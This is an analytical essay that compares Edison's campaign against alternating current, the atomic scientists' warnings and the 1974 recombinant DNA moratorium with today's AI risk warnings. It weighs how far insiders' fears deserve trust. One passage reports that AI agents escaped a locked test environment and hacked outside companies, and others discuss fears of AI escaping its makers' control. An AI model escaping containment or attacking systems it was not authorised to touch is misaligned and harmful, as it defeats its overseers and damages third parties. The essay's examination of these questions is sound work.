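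Historians at the Thomas A. Edison Papers count at least five deaths from high-voltage lines in New York in the last four months of 1889. The list of victims that Brown sent to Edison that October includes linemen and a fruit dealer.

National totals are less reliable. Brown publicly attributed thirty deaths to alternating current, but Hughes notes that Westinghouse's agents investigated and found only one that alternating current might have caused. Both sides had reasons to favor the totals they reported. Brown also attributed some of the deaths on his list to "pulsating" current, an uneven direct current that many street-lighting companies used. The deaths were therefore better evidence against high voltage and bad wiring than against alternating current in particular.

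Edison had some evidence that alternating current was more dangerous than direct current. He cited the French scientist d'Arsonval, who had killed animals with alternating current at just over 120 volts, whereas 420 volts from a battery killed only after the current was repeatedly interrupted. But Edison exaggerated the difference when he wrote that alternating current through any living body meant "instantaneous death". On 6 August 1890, New York used its electric chair for the first time, on William Kemmler. He was still breathing after the first shock, and the executioners had to give him a second.

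### Why Edison thought the danger was permanent

Many New Yorkers wanted the wires buried. Edison replied that no known insulation would contain high voltage for long, and that burial would move the deaths into manholes, houses, shops and offices. He compared it to trying to make a nitroglycerine factory safe by putting it underground.

Edison had seen his own company's buried wires fail. Near Wall Street, two of them had crossed, and the current had melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones above. These wires carried only 110 volts, and he asked readers to imagine the result at 2,000. Yet he assured them that such accidents on his network cost the company money but put the public in no danger.

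Edison was wrong about what other engineers could do. Chicago and most European cities already required companies to bury high-voltage lines. In December 1889 New York began cutting down its overhead wires, which left many streets dark that winter, and companies moved their lines underground. Better insulation, safer transformers, fuses and regular inspection made alternating current safe enough for ordinary homes. By 1917 it accounted for more than 95% of American electricity, according to Hughes. Cables under city streets now carry it at far higher voltages than Edison thought possible to contain. People still die when they touch live wires, but rules and equipment can keep that risk small.

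The household supply was never as dangerous as the street lines. The Edison Electric Light Company itself noted in its 1888 pamphlet that Westinghouse's lamps ran at about half the voltage of Edison's, but only to argue that Westinghouse's customers would need more copper in their house wiring.

### Rules that suited their authors

Edison wanted the law to limit direct current to 600 or 700 volts and said he would prefer to "prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents". His own network in New York never exceeded 220 volts, so these rules would have hardly affected him but would have closed Westinghouse's stations. He denied that he was arguing for a monopoly.

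Edison also took part in hearings in Virginia in February 1890 on a bill to restrict high voltages. Hughes records that the bill's opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen Virginia towns with electricity used the Edison system. The bill failed. Westinghouse also proposed a safety rule, under which homes would receive only current that a transformer had separated from the main lines. Direct current cannot pass through a transformer, so the rule would have excluded Edison's system.

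Some of Edison's proposals were sensible. He suggested that the city inspect electrical systems as it already inspected steam boilers. The president of the Board of Health agreed in the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* that safety required thorough inspection and limits on the current. Inspectors could have made Westinghouse repair his wires without putting him out of business.

Edison's opposition to alternating current also risked losing his company business. The company had bought the rights to a European alternating-current system in 1886, but he objected to using them even though Johnson had warned that it could not compete in small towns with direct current alone. Someone who cared only about money might have used the patents. The Thomas A. Edison Papers historians think that some of his motives were plainly self-serving, but that he sincerely believed alternating current did more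 damage to the body than direct current and that high voltage did not belong in city streets. He may have found these beliefs easier to accept because he had built his business and reputation on direct current.

Edison profited little from the campaign. In 1892 his company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sold alternating-current systems, and he left the lighting business.

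### What carries over to AI

Edison's simplest motive was to get people to buy his product instead of Westinghouse's, and most of the AI warnings lack that motive. When Dario Amodei warns that AI agents might take over the internet, he is describing a class of product that Anthropic sells, and a frightened customer has no obvious reason to choose Anthropic's version. Critics say AI companies gain from such warnings in other ways, through publicity or favourable rules. An AI company acts more like Edison when it calls a competitor's models unsafe or asks for a safety standard that only its own models meet.

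In both cases, though, a person with something to gain may be reporting a real danger. A New Yorker who dismissed Edison's article as salesmanship would have been right about his motives but would have missed that the wires were dangerous. Edison was reliable on what he could observe, such as failed insulation and dead linemen, but he was poor at predicting what other engineers would later achieve. Warnings that nobody will be able to control a future AI system are also partly predictions about other people's engineering. Experience with today's systems may not make those predictions accurate, and they could as easily be too hopeful as too gloomy.

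The public could also check Edison's claims in ways that it cannot check claims about catastrophic AI risk. Coroners recorded the deaths, and other cities had already buried their wires. Each accident killed one person or a few, and engineers could repair the fault before the next one. Trial and error made alternating current safe, but this is weak evidence that it would do the same for advanced AI, because there might be no chance to make repairs after an AI catastrophe.

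## The atomic scientists' warnings, 1939 to 1947

The atomic scientists are the most cited precedent for AI researchers' warnings. Unlike Edison, who warned about a competitor's product, they warned about a danger that came from their own work. But they did not always ask for restraint. In 1939 a few physicists urged the American government to speed up research that might lead to a bomb. In 1945 some of the same people urged it not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning.

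### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a particle striking an atom's nucleus released two more, those two could release four, and so on. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

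In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such research quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He doubted that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he himself thought it meant taking precautions.

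By mid-March both had found that each fission released about two neutrons, as Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris was discovering. Szilard and his friends asked laboratories outside the dictatorships to submit their papers to journals, which would establish credit, but to delay publication. Leading British physicists, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and a laboratory in Washington agreed. Joliot refused. His team doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, feared losing credit and funding, and had read a mistaken news report that Americans had already announced the same result. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The paper prompted physicists in Germany and Britain to write to their governments, which began supporting uranium research.

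Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit, without any government order, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Restraint also required sacrifices from scientists such as Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who held back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Biologists later looked to the atomic scientists' example when they debated pausing their own experiments.

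### The letter to Roosevelt

While trying to slow Germany down, Szilard also wanted the United States to hurry. In July 1939 he and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August. Szilard most likely wrote it, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), and Einstein later called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life.

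Einstein (1939) was careful in his technical claims. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, he told Roosevelt that a chain reaction was almost certainly achievable soon, but that bombs were "much less certain". He warned that one bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that the government keep in contact with the physicists, secure uranium ore and help find money to speed up experiments. He ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

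Einstein knew of the results from manuscripts by Fermi and Szilard. He could judge their reasoning, but he had no evidence of his own, so his signature did more to attract attention than to strengthen the case.

The letter helped bring about the first official uranium committee, which obtained $6,000 for materials. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, puts all the uranium projects approved by November 1941 at about $300,000. A single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. The government decided on a large expansion only that December, after British scientists and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had separately concluded that a bomb was feasible. The expanded work became the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

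### Danger as a reason to build first

Szilard argued that a terrible weapon might be possible, that a ruthless government might get it, and that the United States therefore needed to get it first. In June 1945, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) confirmed that fear of a German bomb had been the scientists' main motive.

Germany turned out to be far behind and never built a working reactor. The physicists could not have known this in 1939, and their decision may have been reasonable given what they knew. But Germany surrendered two months before the first American test, and the project continued even though the danger that had justified it was gone.

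Founders of AI companies have made much the same argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman asked about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI", according to emails quoted by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company's decision to develop a potentially dangerous technology "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

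Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The stated plan is to set an example that competitors will copy. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called building too fast "reckless". But Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The case for going first was simpler with the bomb. An American bomb could deter Germany from using one, because each side could retaliate. Owning an AI system offers no such protection if the fear is that such systems will escape their makers' control. Going first then helps only if the first builder is more careful than the next one would be, or can use its systems to defend against dangerous ones, as Amodei hopes.

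Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. In Lifland's view, the United States should resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Even this critic accepts racing as a last resort, so the disagreement is mainly over whether anyone has seriously tried the alternative. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has used the Manhattan Project as a warning against racing. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Zhao cautions that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

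Scientists risk little by giving a warning that ends with a request to fund their own research. The physicists gave better evidence of their sincerity in their later warnings, when they asked the government to hold back a weapon it had just paid them to build.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, chaired a committee of seven scientists, including Szilard, at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. On 11 June 1945 they proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make other countries less willing to trust American proposals for international control.

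Five days later, four of the project's most senior physicists gave the opposite advice. Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton wrote in the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee advising the government on the bomb agreed on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

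Szilard then drafted a petition to President Harry Truman and toned it down over several versions. He had opposed any use of the bomb, but in the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he asked Truman not to use it unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed it on 17 July, including Szilard, Wigner, many junior chemists and research assistants, and a dozen people who worked in biology or health.

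Truman never saw Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the military stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Szilard sent the petition through official channels to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves held it until August, and an assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret.

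Groves had been looking for evidence against Szilard since at least 4 July but found nothing he could use. Lesser-known signatories had less protection. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks the purpose was retaliation. Few signatories stayed in weapons work, though some left because they objected to it.

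### How the forecasts turned out

Franck's committee made forecasts specific enough to check.

| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy would protect the United States for no more than "a few years" | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 | Right |
| Controlling known uranium deposits would not preserve a monopoly | The Soviet Union mined uranium at home and in Eastern Europe | Right |
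| Other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet test came four years later | Right |
| They might draw level in eight to ten years | Both countries had tested thermonuclear weapons by 1953, but the United States still had far more warheads | Partly right |
| Without international control, an arms race would begin once the world knew of the bomb | Stalin set up a special committee to build one two weeks after Hiroshima, and both countries went on to build tens of thousands of warheads | Right |
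| A bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ready in ten years | Los Alamos tested one on 16 July 1945 | Wrong by almost ten years |

The committee's estimate was much closer than that of Groves, who thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. Its reasoning was also mostly sound. Physicists everywhere knew the basic science, and Soviet scientists were capable of repeating the work. But Soviet spies at Los Alamos also helped, and the committee had not discussed espionage.

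The mistake about the bomb's power shows how little some insiders knew. Groves had divided the project so that people learned only what their own jobs required, and the Chicago scientists were not designing the weapon.

Nobody can tell whether the committee was right that a surprise attack would ruin the chances of international control. In December 1946 a United Nations commission voted to send its report on control to the Security Council, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1947). No agreement followed. But the Soviet Union had begun its own bomb programme during the war, and it might have rejected control even if the United States had first demonstrated the bomb on a barren island.

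### Whether nuclear war was likely

Franck and his colleagues also wrote that an arms race was "likely" to lead to war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so this forecast has not come true.

It is hard to say how wrong the committee's forecast was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet test in 1949, war by 2026 would have been more likely than not, but there would still have been a 46% chance of avoiding it. At 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding it would have been 93%. The peaceful outcome is about twice as probable under the lower risk, which is weak evidence that the committee was too pessimistic. The forecast also assumed that there would be no effective international control, and the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to some limits on their weapons.

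The committee was more clearly mistaken about how Americans might protect themselves. It knew of only one effective alternative to international control, scattering the country's cities and industries, and it doubted that the threat of retaliation would prevent an attack. Americans did not scatter their cities, and the government relied on that threat instead.

Several of the Chicago scientists went on warning in public. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published its first issue in December 1945. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf designed a cover for it showing a clock at seven minutes to midnight, to express the urgency she had noticed at the scientists' meetings (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2017). The editors moved the clock to two minutes in 1953. In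 2026 the Bulletin's board set it at 85 seconds, closer to midnight than ever before, citing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The clock expresses the board's judgement but gives no probability or date, so no one can check it as they can check the Franck Report.

### What the physicists knew

The physicists could explain how a bomb would work and calculate whether it was possible. If every fission causes two more, after 80 rounds about 2⁸⁰ nuclei are splitting at once, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In practice some neutrons escape or hit something else, so the chain reaction grows only if, on average, more than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. Separate teams measured the quantities that determined this, and the test in July 1945 showed that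 a bomb worked.

Even so, good physicists disagreed at first. In 1939 Bohr, Fermi and Joliot all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon, because they were thinking of tons of natural uranium, which would not have made one. The case that a bomb was possible became much stronger in spring 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain worked out that enough of the rare form, uranium-235, could be separated.

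The scientists could not tell from physics whether Japan would surrender after a demonstration or whether Stalin would accept inspectors. The Scientific Panel disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems, and Franck's committee said it did not presume to speak with authority on national policy. The two groups knew the same physics but gave opposite advice. The committee was right about the arms race partly because its forecast depended heavily on what foreign scientists could do, which its members were well placed to judge.

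AI researchers have no equivalent of the neutron count, because no agreed calculation shows how capable a system must be before its makers lose control of it. What AI researchers are expert in is also disputed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Axios reported. The incident is direct evidence that agents can do harmful things nobody asked them to do. Amodei argues that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, but whether that happens depends on how quickly their abilities grow and how well safeguards improve. The evidence may be at the stage nuclear physics had reached in early 1939, when the danger was real but nobody had measured the important quantities, or it may be closer to 1933, when Szilard was worried about reactions that would not have worked.

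### Nuclear war as a model for later fears

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, technology policy specialist James Lewis argues that people learned from nuclear weapons to expect technology to end the world. Lewis calls these weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. Films about nuclear war and uncontrolled science then spread this expectation, which Lewis thinks people now apply to AI without good reason.

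AI researchers borrow from nuclear history. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, has compared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. This gives some support to the view that shared stories help spread the alarm. But Lewis assumes the warnings are false and then explains why people believe them. The same history could also make people quicker to notice a real danger.

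Lewis's list of failed predictions also has a weak entry, a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Lewis contrasts this with 7 million deaths from Covid-19, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was much closer than Lewis suggests.

Nuclear history has also influenced proposals for controlling AI. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a way to coordinate a worldwide slowdown, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Franck's committee thought inspectors could ration uranium ore or track every pound mined. Anthropic said AI companies would also need to show credibly that they had slowed down, but gave few details of how.

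## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments with a new way of combining genes. Several of the eleven had helped to develop the method. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had raised the alarm, rather than the politicians, religious groups or journalists "one might expect".

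This alarm is the closest of the four to the AI warnings. The biologists warned about their own research and then paused it. Twenty years later, Berg concluded that the people who had seen no danger were right.

### Joining genes from different species

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different sources. By 1973 biologists had an easy way to make it. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs and leaves matching "sticky" ends, so pieces from any two organisms will stick together. Another enzyme seals the join. The biologist then puts the combined DNA into a bacterium, often as a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. One bacterium soon becomes a colony of millions, all carrying the added DNA.

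Researchers usually chose *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut, where it can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) feared that ordinary gut bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics, start making a toxin, or spread genes from tumour viruses and so cause cancer.

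For any of this to happen, an altered bacterium had to leave the laboratory, survive in someone's gut, and then use the foreign gene or pass it to another microbe. In 1974 biologists had few measurements of how likely these steps were.

### Pollack's telephone call

The worry began with an experiment planned in Berg's laboratory. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to copy the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Mertz's instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack did not want anyone putting tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that grows in the gut. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima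 condition".

According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was indignant at first, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. Mertz dropped it for good because she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

Mertz had worried about genetic engineering before she reached Stanford. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she took a course from Ethan Signer, a biologist who lectured on the possible military and eugenic uses of genetic engineering. This supports the social explanation of alarm, in which people pick up their fears from teachers and friends. But *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that she had not seriously considered the danger Pollack described until he raised it.

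In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, discovered EcoRI's sticky ends, and she used them to join SV40 to a bacterial plasmid. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put the result into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised it instead. Yi thinks that if she had not held back, she could well have been the first person to clone a gene. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned genes in 1973 using bacterial plasmids. Another of Berg's students then joined them, without telling Berg, and copied frog genes in *E. coli*.

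Some of the early evidence was reassuring. In January 1973 Berg gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the dangers of laboratory viruses. They found no proof that any of these viruses caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. Tests later showed that all of Berg's staff had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

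Francis Black of Yale told the meeting that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that he could not accept the deaths so easily, because the victims might have nothing to do with the research.

### The Berg letter

Once Cohen and Boyer had made the method easy, other scientists began asking Berg for materials. Some wanted to put tumour viruses into bacteria, an experiment Berg had decided not to do. "I was really shocked," he said in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. When he asked callers about the dangers, some had not thought about them at all.

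In June 1973 scientists at a conference on DNA asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The academy turned to Berg, who met a small group at MIT the following April. *Science* published their letter on 26 July 1974. Its eleven signatories included Watson, Cohen, Boyer and the virologist David Baltimore. The letter cited experiments by four of the signatories as examples of what biologists could now do.

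Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They also advised caution in adding animal DNA to bacteria, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the moratorium would delay worthwhile research.

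The eleven signatories were eminent, but they all lacked data on the danger and had not each found it in separate experiments. Baltimore later said, "Ignorance led to fear." The signatories' agreement was good evidence that nobody could yet rule the danger out, but much weaker evidence that it was real.

Many scientists disliked the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). Baltimore set aside polio experiments that used the new method. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped work he had already begun. The physicists' attempt to keep fission secret in 1939 had failed when one team refused to join, but the biologists' request was easier to accept because the pause was short and covered only some experiments. The NIH also paid for most of the research, so a scientist who ignored the request might have put future grants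 at risk.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. When a panel proposed elaborate safety rules, Anderson asked which of its members had handled microbes that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. Many molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics and knew more about DNA than about infection. But specialists could be cautious too. Andrew Lewis, a virologist who worked with SV40 hybrids, at first wanted stricter rules than the rest of the animal virus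 panel.

Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the panel's restrictions. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the NIH and one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped to start. Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks, but others saw this as a reason for caution.

To get around the deadlock, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted breeding bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, in addition to sealing the laboratories themselves. On the last evening of the meeting, lawyers spoke about who would be liable if a technician fell ill or a microbe escaped. Berg recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience", so the scientists may have agreed to rules partly to protect themselves.

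The organisers worked through the night on a statement that research should resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a ban on the most dangerous. Only four or five people voted against it the next day. They included Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the Berg letter, though Cohen objected to approving a text whose wording he had not seen.

The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes their two containment scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and exit showers. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard K-12 strain, to EK3. At the middle level, EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

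### The mayor of Cambridge

By then the dispute had spread to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists objected, and scientists worried about safety invited a city councillor to observe the university's review. A local newspaper ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary noticed and passed to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

Vellucci had spent years picking fights with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He asked whether the research was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". But *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that he also had more ordinary concerns. He suspected his father had died of a disease caught at work in the city, and he wanted to know why anyone would put such a laboratory in a crowded neighbourhood. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included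 biologists, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

After a hearing that lasted until one in the morning, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of local residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning Harvard biologist. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, Wald (1976) had contrasted the new experiments with three billion years of slow and painful evolution.

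In February 1977 the council let the work resume under the NIH rules, with some additions and a ban on P4 research. Time described the council's terms as only slightly stricter than the NIH rules. A board of mostly people with no training in biology had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar.

Vellucci was a claims-maker about public health. The activists led by Jeremy Rifkin were closer to moral entrepreneurs, because they also objected to genetic engineering on ethical grounds. They disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, chanting "we will not be cloned". Outsiders have since taken up AI researchers' warnings in a similar way.

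The biologists found they could not take their warning back. In 1981 the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, whose company wanted to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, said he would swallow anything it made. A Somerville alderman replied that if the work had frightened scientists five years earlier, they could imagine how residents felt. The company went elsewhere. Vellucci had come to like the jobs and taxes that biotechnology promised. Before a 1982 vote, he privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the hearing but wanted the firm in Cambridge.

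### Berg against the controls

By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA. The best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created an 11-member national commission. Six of its members would have been non-biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The commission could have licensed laboratories, sent inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported in 1977.

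Berg travelled the country arguing against such controls. He told Congress that political control over the content and methods of research would stifle creativity, and he wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". But many scientists wanted a national law because it could replace differing local rules. Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened its language on federal standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The chairman of a House committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new one. None of the bills became law.

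In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his 1974 letter. He wrote that his assessment had changed strikingly because more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published the revision, because Kennedy dropped his bill and the political pressure eased. Berg's change of mind fits the credibility reading, on which insiders should become less alarmed when tests go well, but it is not strong evidence because he also wanted to get on with his research.

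### A patent filed during the pause

Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method four months after the moratorium began. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's technology licensing, had suggested it after reading a *New York Times* article in May 1974 about the method's uses in farming and medicine. Cohen was reluctant, but he submitted an invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before *Science* printed the letter that he and Boyer had signed.

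The suspicious-looking timing has a simpler explanation in American patent law, which gave inventors a year after publication to apply. The first paper had appeared in November 1973.

In February 1975 Reimers, a Stanford official, recorded concern about how other scientists would see the university's motives, since it was seeking a patent while advising them to "go slow". Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and Yi cites another historian's view that Berg feared the news would derail the safety discussions. At Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss the application with Robert Helling, a co-author who had been left out of it.

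Cohen said he would not profit personally from the patent, and argued that Stanford could use it to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. In early 1977, however, researchers in San Francisco cloned rat insulin genes using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and they kept working with the clones after discovering the mistake. Yi sees little evidence that patents made the research safer.

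Boyer, who had signed the warning that led to the guidelines, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene but did not restrict artificial genes in the same way, so Genentech paid chemists to build one. The company made human insulin before its competitors did, and its shares doubled in value as soon as they went on sale in October 1980.

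There is no sign that he planned this. Boyer was already thinking about making hormones in 1974, but Genentech did not yet exist, and one of the chemists recalled that the controversy had changed the company's plans. The warning was also a poor way to attract investors, since it raised the possibility that the technology might cause an epidemic.

### How the fear turned out

Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done "literally millions" of experiments without incident, and that nobody had documented a public health hazard. They concluded that those who had seen no risk were right.

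Their figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. If each experiment had a 3 in a million chance of causing a harmful accident, a million experiments would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one. No such accident is known, so the true rate is probably lower, assuming that the experiments were alike and that someone would have noticed any harm.

The precautions do not explain recombinant DNA's good safety record, though precautions might explain why the Y2K problem did little harm. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to its lowest level of concern, and by 1995 good high schools were teaching the method. If containment had been preventing epidemics, some should have appeared after it was relaxed, but none did.

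Biologists also learned why the danger was so small. By 1977 specialists had concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Animal genes turned out to contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria generally cannot use the genes in their natural form. Species also exchange genes in nature, which weakened the argument that biologists were crossing a barrier that evolution had maintained.

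The general fear that routine gene splicing might start an epidemic was mistaken. Some experiments would still be reckless, such as giving a dangerous microbe resistance to the drugs doctors use against it, and parts of the Asilomar agreement remained in the NIH guidelines in 1990.

### Whether the pause was a mistake

Watson came to regret signing the letter. He called himself a "jackass" for doing so and the moratorium "a silly emotional response". He thought frightened scientists had brought the political trouble on themselves. In 1977 Berg would not say whether he would call for a moratorium again, only that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". He and Singer later argued that scientists had won trust by being open, and that this helped them avoid restrictive national laws. We can't know whether silence would have gone better. Critics such as Signer were already speaking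 out, so the public might have heard about the risks anyway, from people who wanted to stop the work altogether.

Fredrickson, who led the NIH during the controversy, insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm, because the participants could not have known about it. That is fair to their decision, but the outcome still matters in judging how far to trust insiders' fears. Berg and Mertz knew the method as well as anyone, and they gave up a likely scientific first. That was good evidence that they were sincere, but it could not show that their fears were correct, and the danger turned out not to be there.

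Defenders of the moratorium usually argue that it was a precaution that did little harm. That depends on how long it delayed the benefits of the research. Suppose, for illustration, that recombinant DNA would eventually save 10,000 lives a year. Delaying all of those benefits by seven months would lead to nearly 6,000 more deaths. To justify that, the pause would have had to reduce the chance of an epidemic that killed a million people by about 0.6 percentage points. If it delayed the benefits by only a month, a reduction of less than 0.1 points would be enough. The shorter delay is more plausible, because much research continued and useful products took longer than expected for technical reasons.

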